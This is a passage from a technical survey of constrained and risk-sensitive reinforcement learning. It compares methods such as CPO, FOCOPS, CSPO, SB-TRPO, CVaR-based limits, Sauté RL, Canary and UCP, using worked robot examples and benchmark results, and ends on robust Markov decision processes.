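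Results on the "last iterate" cover the final policy instead. The common technique is to add a small bonus for randomness, τ times the policy's entropy, so that each price has exactly one best policy. With this bonus, the robot's best probability of going fast is

p = 1/(1 + e^((ν − 6)/τ)),

which falls smoothly as the price rises. At τ = 0.5, a price of 6.69 gives p = 0.2 and no other policy is as good. In larger problems the bonus also shifts the answer slightly, so τ has to be small.

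*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) combines this bonus with a similar term for the multiplier and proves that the final policy converges to an optimal one. Its second method converges faster by using a prediction of the next change in the gradients. Many later proofs assumed that an episode may begin in any state, which is false for a robot that always starts from its charging station. Lu and colleagues removed this assumption. The computation their primal-dual method needs grows as 1/ε^3.5 for a target error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many policy updates. With an earlier method that also avoided the assumption but covered only tasks of fixed length, halving the error took about 1,000 times as many.

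These theorems cover tables of action probabilities and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in given features. They do not extend to the neural networks in the benchmarks, and they apply only to the end of training, so earlier policies may break the limit.

### Projection and first-order updates

Other researchers still solved a small constrained problem at every update, as CPO does, but looked for simpler ways to solve it. In the earlier two-parameter example, the trust region has radius 1, only the first parameter affects cost, and the policy's cost is 0.2 below its limit. CPO's step is (0.20, 0.98), with a predicted reward gain of 1.18.

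Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) first takes the best step for reward, ignoring cost, and then moves the result to the nearest point that meets the limit. In the example, the first step leads to (0.71, 0.71) and the second to (0.20, 0.71), for a gain of 0.91. PCPO gives up some reward because it chooses the first step without accounting for the second. It needs no separate recovery rule, since it can project from any point. But a policy that is 1.5 over its limit would move to (−1.5, 0.71), well outside the trust region, where the gradients may no longer be accurate.

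First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), which Zhang, Vuong and Ross published in 2020, solves nearly the same problem as CPO but does so for action probabilities before turning to network parameters. The ideal new policy has the form

π'(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)·exp((A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a))/λ).

With λ = 2, an action with an advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1 has its probability multiplied by 1.65 when ν = 1 and by 0.61 when ν = 3, before rescaling. FOCOPS then uses ordinary gradient steps to train the network to imitate this policy, so it doesn't need to compute the curvature matrix H. However, the network only approximates the ideal policy, and FOCOPS adjusts ν gradually, which brings back the lag of primal-dual training.

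Constrained Update Projection (CUP), from 2022, also avoids H. Like PCPO, it improves reward first and then projects back towards the limit, but it builds its bounds on reward and cost from the smoothed advantage estimates that practitioners already use. *CSPO* objects that the projections in FOCOPS and CUP mainly enforce the limit and need not lead to the best policy within it.

### Switching, penalties and barriers

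CRPO, which Xu, Liang and Lan published in 2021, has no multiplier. It takes a step that reduces cost if the estimated cost is over the limit, and a step that raises reward otherwise. In the example, the first full-length step leads to (0.71, 0.71), which is 0.51 over the limit, and the second moves back by (−1, 0). The total gain is 0.41, about a third of the gain predicted for one CPO step.

Because each step of a switching method follows one objective and ignores the other, the policy moves back and forth across its limit. PCRPO, a 2024 successor, makes the switch less abrupt by averaging the two gradients after removing from each the part that directly opposes the other. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) left both methods out of its comparison because their code was not public, so there is less independent evidence about switching than about the other families.

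Penalty methods turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one, but with a penalty that depends on the limit. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) maximises

J(π) − κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d).

With κ = 7, each extra 0.1 in the robot's probability of going fast adds 0.6 to this objective below the limit and subtracts 0.1 above it. The best policy is therefore p = 0.2, which no fixed penalty on the whole cost could single out. However, κ has to exceed 6, the reward gained per unit of extra cost, and this threshold is not known in advance. P3O raises κ step by step to a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling is too low, the policy remains unsafe, but a high ceiling magnifies every error in the estimated cost gradient.

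Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) uses a barrier in place of a penalty:

J(π) + (1/t)·log(d − J_C(π)).

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches its limit, so the cost at the optimum is always strictly below the limit. For the robot, the optimum is at p = 0.2 − 1/(6t), or 0.183 when t = 10. A larger t gives up less reward but makes the barrier steeper and harder to optimise. The logarithm is also undefined for a policy over the limit, as a newly initialised network may well be. Stooke and colleagues point out that noisy cost estimates cause the same difficulty. In the tests in *CSPO*, IPO ended above the limit of 25 on several tasks, with costs of 30.4 for the humanoid and 34.7 on Car-Button, though an exact barrier would have prevented this.

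### A limit in every state, and a safer trust region

The methods so far treat the limit as a single condition on the whole run. Chow and colleagues, in work from 2018 and 2019, turned it into a separate condition for each state using a Lyapunov function, a tool for proving that physical systems are stable. The function L(s) acts as an allowance for future cost. The allowance at the start may not exceed d, and in every state the policy must satisfy

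C(s) + γ·E[L(s')] ≤ L(s),

where C(s) is the expected cost of the next action and L is never negative. Applying the inequality at each step of a run and adding up the results shows that the total expected cost is at most L at the starting state, and so at most d.

The designer can now check actions one state at a time and, for example, replace an unsafe action with the nearest one that fits the allowance. But the designer must first find a suitable L, typically from a policy already known to be safe. An allowance that is too small in some state rules out good behaviour there, and a learned L is only as reliable as its estimates. Stooke and colleagues describe these methods as laborious to implement and hard to tune, with mixed experimental gains over Lagrangian methods.

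C-TRPO, the method of Milosevic and colleagues, changes the shape of the trust region. It adds a barrier term to the KL divergence, so that a policy close to the limit counts as far away however similar its actions are. Let u be the room under the limit now and u' the room after the update. With a logarithmic barrier, the added distance is

u'/u − 1 − log(u'/u).

Suppose the robot goes fast with probability 0.1, which is 0.1 below the limit. Raising the probability to 0.19 adds 1.40 to the distance, while lowering it to 0.01 adds 0.26. The distance to a policy exactly at the limit is infinite.

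If costs were known exactly, every policy in this trust region would be safe. In practice, C-TRPO has to predict a new policy's cost from data already collected, as CPO does, and it switches to only reducing cost once a policy exceeds its limit. Because it slows down near the limit, it can also collect less reward than CPO.

### Underestimated costs

All of these updates depend on estimates of future cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* argues that these estimates are systematically too low. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is wrong by 2 in either direction with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, an average of 9. Reducing estimated cost therefore favours actions whose cost the network underestimates, and the error spreads to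 earlier states as training continues.

The paper compares the networks' cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low for both CPO and PID Lagrangian training. This could partly explain why CPO kept exceeding the cost limit in the 2019 benchmark, a pattern that suggested an error mostly in one direction. However, CPO measures the current policy's total cost directly from its records, so the bias enters only through the advantages, where an equal error in every state would cancel out. The bias does harm when it is larger in dangerous states than in safe ones.

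Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) stores recent unsafe states in compressed form. It compares each new state with the ten most similar entries and adds an extra cost that grows with the similarity. The weight on this extra cost rises when past cost estimates were too low and falls when they were too high. MICE resembles the cost shaping of 2017 but uses stored states instead of a failure predictor.

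The guarantee for one update becomes

J_C(π') ≤ d − M + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where M is the expected discounted total of the extra cost. This is tighter than CPO's bound by M. At the 2017 settings the last term is still about 5,600 times ε_C, so the experiments matter more.

MICE was tested on four navigation tasks (Point and Car on Goal and Circle) and four running tasks with speed limits. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six seeds and a constraint limit of 25. MICE broke this limit much less during training than the comparison methods, which included PID Lagrangian training, CUP and two methods designed for zero violations, and it earned similar or higher returns on most tasks. On the running tasks, it stayed within the constraint limit throughout.

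Simply adding caution, by replacing the remembered cost with a constant, did not work as well. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The experiments assumed that the environment reports every unsafe state correctly. A faulty sensor would fill the memory with the wrong states.

### Returning to the limit faster

*CSPO* addresses how to correct a policy after it violates a constraint. As in the PID work, the multiplier responds too slowly, but *CSPO* adds that the right size of correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. If c is the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit and b is the cost gradient, the shortest step back to the limit has length c/‖b‖. With an excess of 0.5, the step length is 0.5 for a gradient of length 1 and 0.1 for a gradient of length 5. A rule that ignores the gradient corrects too little in the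 first case or overshoots in the second.

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, the method that the paper's title abbreviates, therefore trains the policy with the multiplier

ν + ρ·max(0, c)/‖b‖²,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the correction aims to remove. The second term disappears within the limit, so it leaves the solution of the original problem unchanged. Only ν itself carries over to the next update.

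The comparison covers CSPO and 11 other methods on nine tasks, with five seeds. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return among the methods that stayed within the limit, though sometimes by a small margin. On Point-Goal, its return was 23.8, against 23.1 for APPO, a primal-dual method with a quadratic penalty that does not account for the gradient's length. On HalfCheetah, a running task, FOCOPS (2,871) and C-TRPO (2,749) stayed within the limit and had much higher returns than CSPO (2,008).

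The paper also measures how often policies break the limit and how many rounds of training they need to get back under it. CSPO did well on both measures. For the humanoid, it recovered in an average of 2.3 rounds where cost was least sensitive to the parameters and 6.2 where cost was most sensitive, because it deliberately makes smaller corrections when sensitivity is high. It kept at least about 99 per cent of its return in both cases. These measures leave out the first 30 per cent of training, when the policy has learned least about what is dangerous, so they reveal little about early exploration. The programmer also has to choose ρ, which was 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation.

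### When no unsafe event is acceptable

A limit of 25 makes sense for wear on a machine but not for collisions with people. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and found that CPO then becomes overly cautious. In their example, the agent first chooses whether to enter a rewarding state and, once there, chooses between a safe and an unsafe action. The best policy enters and acts safely. A policy that sometimes picks the unsafe action exceeds the limit, so CPO takes recovery steps. These steps never make entering more likely, because entering can lead to harm. CPO ends up with a safe policy that earns less reward than it could have.

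Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) computes the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of it, 75 per cent in the main experiments. Each update combines the best step for reward with the best step for cost. In the two-parameter example with a policy 1.5 over its limit, CPO's recovery step is (−1, 0), while SB-TRPO's step is (−0.75, 0.10), which cuts the predicted loss of reward from 1 to 0.65. The exact best step under the 75 per cent requirement would be (−0.75, 0.66), with a loss of only 0.09, but Wagner and colleagues considered that calculation too numerically fragile for large networks.

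For problems with finitely many states, SB-TRPO's idealised update provably reaches the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. Experiments compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training for 20 million steps with five seeds. On Car-Circle, 99 per cent of SB-TRPO's episodes had no unsafe steps, and its return was 7.5. CPO was equally safe but had a return of 0.96. CPO's updates on this task were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, a sign that it spent much of training in recovery.

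On Point-Goal, only 68 per cent of SB-TRPO's episodes were safe, compared with 86 per cent for CPO, whose return was negative. SB-TRPO's advantage is therefore a better balance between reward and safety, but it still falls far short of enforcing a hard constraint. The paper's main score, "safe reward", counts an unsafe episode as zero, so a collision scores no worse than an episode in which the robot stands still. This is an odd standard for applications where one collision would be a catastrophe.

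### How the families compare

Both of these recent comparisons include Point-Goal. Wagner and colleagues used the hardest level and a limit of zero, while *CSPO* used the usual limit of 25. Because the set-ups differ, numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Return / cost, limit 0 | Return / cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 / 42 | 21.8 / 22.0 |
| PID Lagrangian | −2.3 / 17 | 6.4 / 25.1 |
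| CPO | −1.5 / 9.3 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| PCPO | −1.6 / 18 | 19.8 / 27.1 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 / 88 | 15.6 / 30.8 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 / 8.7 | 19.3 / 24.8 |
| IPO | not tested | 23.4 / 27.5 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 / 18 | not tested |
| CSPO | not tested | 23.8 / 23.7 |

Most final policies are close to the limit of 25 regardless of the method's family, and the choice of method matters more for reward. PPO-Lagrangian, the simplest method in the table, stays within the limit and achieves almost as much reward as the best method. CPO exceeds the limit by about 8 per cent, far less than it did in 2019.

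With a cost limit of zero, CPO and C-TRPO have the lowest costs, but their negative returns suggest that the robots moved away from their goals on balance. FOCOPS has the highest return in the table and is by far the least safe. CUP, another first-order method, showed the same pattern in this test, with a return of 7.2 and a cost of 110. A designer who needs very low cost should therefore expect trust-region methods to fail at the task and first-order projection methods to exceed the limit.

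Safety during training is harder to compare because each paper measures it differently or leaves it out. Wagner and colleagues judge only the final policy and assume that training happens in simulation, where violations do no harm. Under that assumption, oscillation matters little as long as the programmer can pick a good policy at the end, which favours simple primal-dual methods. For a robot that has to learn in the real world, the results for PID control and MICE are more relevant because they include violations from the start of training. Both methods reduced violations by improving the multiplier or the cost estimate inside an existing algorithm, and MICE works with either CPO or PID Lagrangian training.

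## From average cost to the worst outcomes

Most of the methods so far limit the average cost over many runs, so a policy can meet its limit and still occasionally cause a disaster. Stricter limits apply to the probability of a high-cost run, to the average cost of the worst runs, or to the cost of every run. They usually reduce the agent's reward, and most depend on estimates of events that are rare in the training data.

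### What an average limit permits

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the usual Safety Gym limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the limit. A primal-dual method does not correct this, because it adjusts its multiplier using only the average cost.

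The best policy under an average limit may require such a mixture. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that an optimal solution to a CMDP can combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent excessive caution, because the cautious runs keep the average within the limit despite the catastrophic ones. The fast-or-slow robot does this when it goes fast in a fifth of its runs and slow in the rest.

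Tetteh and Fleming also measured the problem in five standard methods, running each final policy for 100 episodes. On the Goal task with the Point robot, CPO's average cost was 19, but the average over the worst tenth of its episodes was 139. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit even on average, with a mean cost of 47 overall and 110 in the worst tenth. Across three navigation tasks, the average cost in the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

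### Three stricter limits

Let Z be the total cost of one run, so that J_C is the average of Z. There are three common alternatives to J_C ≤ d:

- A chance constraint, Pr(Z > d) ≤ ε, lets at most a fraction ε of runs exceed the limit.
- A constraint on conditional value at risk, CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d, limits the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs.
- An almost-sure constraint, Pr(Z ≤ d) = 1, requires every run to stay within the limit, except for events of probability zero.

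A chance constraint does not account for the size of a violation. If the ten bad runs in the example cost 1,000 each instead of 100, the probability of exceeding the limit would still be 0.1, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 would rise from 100 to 1,000. Chow and colleagues consider chance constraints particularly useful when failure is a definite event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. They consider CVaR more informative when the size of the loss matters, as in finance.

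A CVaR constraint also implies a chance constraint. If more than a fraction α of runs cost more than d, the worst fraction α would all cost more than d, so their average would exceed d and violate the CVaR constraint. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the cost of the worst possible run. Some papers, including Chow and colleagues', use α for the remaining share of runs, so an α of 0.9 in those papers corresponds to 0.1 here.

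Suppose the fast-or-slow robot goes fast with probability p, for an expected reward of 4 + 6p. If p is at most 0.2, the worst fifth of its runs includes all the fast ones, each with a cost of 1. The average cost of that fifth is p/0.2, or 5p. Limiting this average to 0.2 therefore limits p to 0.04.

| Limit | Highest chance of going fast | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
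| Cost above 0.2 in at most a fifth of runs | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Average cost of the worst fifth at most 0.2 | 0.04 | 4.24 |
| Cost never above 0.2 | 0 | 4 |

The chance constraint has no extra effect here, because going fast always costs the same amount.

### The threshold formula for CVaR

Finding the worst runs seems to require sorting all of them, which is awkward for methods that work with averages. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the solution to a small minimisation problem:

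CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + (1/α)·E[max(0, Z − t)] }.

The auxiliary threshold t separates ordinary runs from bad ones, and only the part of a run's cost above t enters the average. Suppose ten runs are equally likely, five with no cost and the others costing 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The worst fifth is the last two runs, whose costs average 70. With α = 0.2, the expression in braces is 75 at t = 20, 70 at t = 40 and 75 at t = 50. Its minimum is 70, which matches the average of the worst fifth.

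For any fixed t, the formula contains only an ordinary expectation. The constraint CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d holds exactly when the formula's value is at most d for some t, so an algorithm can train t as a parameter alongside the policy.

### Estimating the tail from recorded runs

Chow and colleagues put this formula into the Lagrangian and adjust the policy, the threshold and the multiplier together. The threshold rises when more than a fraction α of runs have costs above it and falls when fewer do, so it settles at the cost that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the rest.

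The policy also needs the run's accumulated cost as an input. If the threshold is 30, an action with a cost of 5 does not by itself raise the CVaR when the accumulated cost is 0, but it counts in full when the accumulated cost is already 30. Chow and colleagues therefore add the accumulated cost to the state, so that a Bellman equation holds again and standard learning methods apply.

This approach estimates the tail directly from recorded runs, so it does not assume a particular shape for the cost distribution. Its weakness is that only a few runs determine how the policy should change to reduce costs in the tail, about two out of 100 when α = 0.02.

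### Learning a distribution over costs

The worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the sorting of whole runs with a learned prediction. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that reuses stored experience and rewards the policy for acting randomly. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, describes how WCSAC estimates the mean μ and variance σ² of future cost for each state and action. If future cost follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, its CVaR has a closed form:

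CVaR_α = μ + σ·φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point with a fraction α of the curve to its left. At α = 0.1, CVaR is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. WCSAC puts this value in place of the expected cost and adjusts a multiplier as usual.

Every stored step helps to train the estimates of μ and σ, so the method does not need many disasters in its data, but it relies on the Gaussian assumption. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, with a cost of 100 in one run out of ten, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The formula gives a CVaR of about 63, but the true value is 100. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. For the robot that goes fast with probability 0.04, it gives 0.31 at α = 0.2, where the true value is 0.2, and so makes the robot too cautious.

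*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already used a Gaussian cost model, arguing that CVaR must be quick to calculate because the algorithm needs a value for every stored step at every update, and that the Gaussian's thin tails do little harm because losses are bounded. Measurements in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* contradict the second claim. On two tasks, the cost limit was about six and five standard deviations above the mean cost, respectively. Under a Gaussian, the chances of exceeding it would be on the order of one in a billion and one in ten million, but the true rates were 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

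A later version of WCSAC (2023) replaces the Gaussian with a network trained to predict quantiles, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) argues that the multiplier still depends on the network's estimate of risk. If the network underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent keeps exceeding its cost limit. Updating the multiplier from the costs of completed episodes avoids this dependence, but again leaves few bad runs from which to estimate the tail.

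WCSAC has often been too cautious in benchmarks. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested it on two Safety Gym tasks, where it matched the paper's own method on constraint violations but earned much less reward.

### Tail limits in a trust region

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, combined the Gaussian formula with a CPO-style update. They attributed part of WCSAC's caution to its multiplier, which rises quickly after violations early in training and then makes the policy avoid cost no matter how much reward it gives up. The CPO-style update avoids this problem.

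To limit CVaR in this way, an algorithm must predict the mean and variance of a new policy's cost from the old policy's data. CPO already predicts the mean. TRC trains a second network to predict the square of the total cost, then calculates the variance from the two predictions. Kim and Oh proved an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, then dropped its error term and relied on the trust region to keep the error small. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) instead computes the mean and variance from a single set of learned quantiles.

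Kim and Oh compared methods on the Goal task with a tail fraction of one eighth and a limit of 0.025 violations per step. They scored each method by dividing its return by one plus the number of violations. With the Point robot, TRC scored 12.9, CPO 8.3 and WCSAC −0.2. The CVaR was 0.017 for TRC, 0.058 for CPO and 0.167 for WCSAC. A method based on Chow and colleagues' sampled gradients scored 0.0 with a CVaR of 0.158, which Kim and Oh attributed to noise in the sampled tail.

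These CVaR figures are weaker evidence than they appear because Kim and Oh calculated them from the mean and variance of the violations, using the same Gaussian formula that TRC uses in training. A heavy tail could therefore go undetected in both training and testing.

Policies trained in simulation were also tested on a wheeled Jackal robot. TRC had no collisions in ten runs and a return of 12.5, while CPO hit an obstacle in four of its ten runs. WCSAC also had no collisions, but its return was −0.6. Ten runs are far too few to establish a low failure rate, because a robot that failed in a quarter of its runs would still complete about one in 18 sets of ten without a failure.

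### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aimed at an almost-sure limit, for tasks such as landing a plane. They add to the state the share z of the cost budget that the agent has left. It starts at 1 and changes by

z ← z − c/d

after a step with cost c. While z is at least zero, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, a penalty replaces the reward at every step.

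The constraint becomes part of an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it without a multiplier or an estimate of the tail. With a budget of 0.2, the fast-or-slow robot always goes slow, because going fast uses five times its budget and incurs the penalty. A policy trained this way can also work with different limits, since the only information it needs about the limit is how much budget remains.

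The method assumes that the agent can measure its costs as they occur. The guarantee also depends on the size of the penalty. If an action has one chance in a thousand of breaking the limit and the penalty totals 100, the expected penalty is 0.1, and the agent will take the risk for any extra reward above that. A much larger penalty discourages the risk but makes rare events dominate the learning signal. If random disturbances can break the limit whatever the agent does, no policy satisfies an almost-sure constraint.

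### The worst steps and the worst runs

The threshold formula extends to a wider class of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents. For a cost Z, they have the form

ρ(Z) = min over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] },

where the function g sets how strongly costs above and below the threshold count. The choice g(x) = max(0, x)/α gives CVaR, and g(x) = x gives the ordinary average. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, built a training method that covers the whole class.

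Lee and colleagues apply the measure to the costs of individual steps, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action. For a fixed t, the problem becomes a CMDP with altered rewards and costs, and the earlier zero-duality-gap result applies if some policy stays strictly within the limits. An outer loop adjusts t and the multiplier, and a standard algorithm such as PPO trains the policy between adjustments. The result is exact if the search for t stays in a region where some policy stays strictly within the limits. They acknowledge that nobody knows this region in advance, and they recommend starting from a reasonable guess.

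A limit on the worst steps can't replace a limit on the worst runs. Suppose a robot takes 100 unsafe steps in 100 runs, each with a cost of 1. They may all happen in one run, or there may be one in each run. Apart from discounting, the distribution of costs over steps is the same in both cases, but the worst run has a cost of 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. A limit on the worst steps is suitable for constraints on speed or force, where a single extreme moment does the damage.

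In the experiments, Lee and colleagues added small random disturbances to the robot's actions and trained for 5 to 18 million steps. On four navigation tasks with the Point robot, their method had zero cost in the last ten test episodes. In Button, the cost fell from 151 with unconstrained PPO to zero, while the reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6. The reward fell less in Circle, from 60.2 to 39.2, and rose in Push from 0.9 to 2.4. Ten episodes give little evidence about rare failures, and the outer loop takes a lot of computation because each adjustment requires a nearly optimal policy.

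### Turning a probability into a mean and a variance

A direct way to enforce a chance constraint is to give each run a cost of 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, then limit the average cost. But this signal becomes very sparse when violations are rare. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead uses a condition on the mean and variance that holds for every distribution.

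Cantelli's inequality states that a cost with mean μ and variance σ² exceeds its mean by k or more with probability at most

σ²/(σ² + k²).

Setting k = d − μ, the distance from the mean to the limit, gives a bound on the probability of reaching the limit. This bound is at most ε exactly when

μ + σ·√(1/ε − 1) ≤ d,

provided that the mean is below the limit. With ε = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. A Gaussian would need only about two. No bound that uses just the mean and the variance, and holds for every distribution, can be tighter.

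A chance constraint that allows a cost above 0.2 in a fifth of runs lets the fast-or-slow robot go fast with probability 0.2. The Cantelli version of the same constraint allows a probability of only 0.009 and lowers the expected reward from 5.2 to 4.06, which is even lower than under the CVaR limit. In general, any policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR limit, and any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint.

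Tangri and Calliess call their method Canary. It handles the variance by adding the accumulated cost y to the state. When a step costs c, the square of the total rises by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc,

so the average squared cost is a sum of separate steps, like the ordinary cost, if there is no discounting. The trust-region predictions of CPO then apply to both. If a policy breaks its constraints too badly to repair in one step, Canary first brings the average cost back within the limit and only then reduces the Cantelli quantity.

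The main argument for this caution is that the estimates are less noisy. With N recorded runs, the relative variance of an estimate based on counting violations scales as 1/(pN), where p is the probability of a violation. For CVaR it scales as 1/(εN), and for the Cantelli quantity as 1/(fN), where f is the probability that a run has any cost at all. If N is 1,000, ε is 0.02 and every run has some cost, the Cantelli estimate uses all 1,000 runs, while the CVaR estimate depends on 20.

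The experiments used ε = 0.02 and 30 random seeds per method. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a version of the Safety Gym task, and IcyLake is a small grid with dangerous squares. CVaR-CPO is a trust-region method that limits CVaR using a learned cost distribution. The CPO entry uses the 0-or-1 cost. Each cell gives the share of runs over the limit, then the reward, averaged over the second half of training.

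| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 81 | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 123 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 0.93 |
| CPO | 3.0% / 203 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 0.96 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 1.00 |

Canary had the fewest violations and the lowest reward of these methods on all three tasks. It met the 2 per cent limit in all 30 seeds on EcoAnt and in 87 per cent of seeds on the other two tasks. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was just as reliable across seeds and had a somewhat higher average reward.

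In EcoAnt and PointGoal, none of the 30 policies satisfied the Cantelli constraint, which requires the limit to be seven standard deviations above the mean. The limit was typically six standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and five in PointGoal. The policies still stayed under 2 per cent because the inequality is so cautious that a shortfall of this size did no harm. This supports using a wide margin, but the bound did not guarantee that those policies would stay under 2 per cent.

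Canary loses its advantage in noise when most runs have no cost, because f is then as small as the other probabilities. This may happen when the cost measures collisions, but not when it measures battery use, since every run uses some battery.

### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires return to the idea of a budget in the state and combine it with a multiplier. Their method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), limits the average excess,

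E[max(0, Z − b)],

where b is the budget for one run. Runs below the budget count as zero, so they cannot offset the runs above it. In principle the excess must be zero, which makes this an almost-sure limit. In practice the method allows a small tolerance, because otherwise the multiplier could only rise. A network predicts quantiles of future reward and cost, and the policy learns from the average of its reward minus the price of any excess.

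UCP also starts each training run with a random budget between 0 and 30, so that one policy can later work with different budgets. On the Goal task with the Car robot and a budget of 25, Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared UCP with versions that lack one or more of these parts, using five seeds and 1,000 episodes for each.

| Version | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
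|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost, no budget in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Limit on excess, random budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limit on excess, one fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The first version meets the usual benchmark standard, but almost three runs in ten exceed the budget. UCP cuts that share by two thirds and reduces the return by 9 per cent. Training for a single budget almost eliminates violations but reduces the return further.

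UCP matched or beat the comparison methods on all six velocity tasks and beat them on all 16 navigation tasks. Part of this lead may come from the quantile network and from choosing the budget after training, which most of the other methods do not allow. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tried separate budgets for separate hazards. On a harder Car task, this gave a return of 14.2 and a total cost of 12.5, while a single budget gave a return of 12.5 and a total cost of 17.2. They do not prove that training finds the best policy.

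### Scarce data and excessive caution

The two common objections to tail limits are that bad runs are too rare to learn from and that the resulting policies are too cautious. The rarity of bad runs also affects testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Researchers have tried to get around the shortage by learning a cost distribution from every step, by using the mean and variance of all runs, or by training more often on costly moments. Tetteh and Fleming tested several such remedies on navigation tasks. In one, a quarter of each training batch came from the costliest tenth of recorded steps. They also tried a budget in the state, a tail-based multiplier, a quantile network and a rule that switches to safety in states judged too dangerous. On Point-Goal, none of the settings they measured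 after training brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. As constraints became stricter, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth still cost more than about 130.

The same kinds of method worked on running tasks with a speed limit. A quantile-based version of SAC had a return of 2,868 on HalfCheetah with no cost in any test episode. Lowering the limit on average cost also produced policies with safe tails, though Tetteh and Fleming checked this with only one seed. They suggest that the tail can be controlled when safe episodes with a high return are common. A running robot can slow down slightly and still run well, but a robot that must cross a crowded floor often cannot reach its goal without risking contact. On Point-Button, only 7 per cent of the method's episodes were both safe and in the group where it could earn a high return.

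This explanation fits the results, but the test of stricter constraints used one seed per setting, and the main comparison trained for only a million steps, a tenth of what the 2019 benchmark used for Point and Car. The figures for UCP also suggest that policies can come close to meeting a worst-case limit in navigation. On the Goal task with the Car robot, the worst tenth of its runs had an average cost of about 31. For the version trained for one fixed budget, that average was at most about 26, just above the limit of 25, and its return was 30.1, about four fifths of what the policy with an average limit earned.

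## Guarding against the worst environment

Limits on average cost and limits on the worst runs both assume that the robot will work in the environment where it trained. The original policy of the robot on the ledge has an expected cost of 33.2, so it is feasible under a limit of 40. If the real ledge is narrower than the simulated one and a fall at each step is twice as likely, the same policy has an expected cost of 56.9, and nothing in the training data would have revealed the problem.

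Safe reinforcement learning methods generally assume a fixed environment, as Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. One way to drop this assumption is to list the environments the robot might meet and look for the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process has an uncertainty set U of possible transition probabilities in place of a single table P. If J(π, P) is the return of policy π in environment P, the problem is

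max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P).

Optimising a policy for the worst environment in a set is a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the most damaging environment. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces such models back to 1973. Iyengar and, in a separate paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave them their standard form in 2005.

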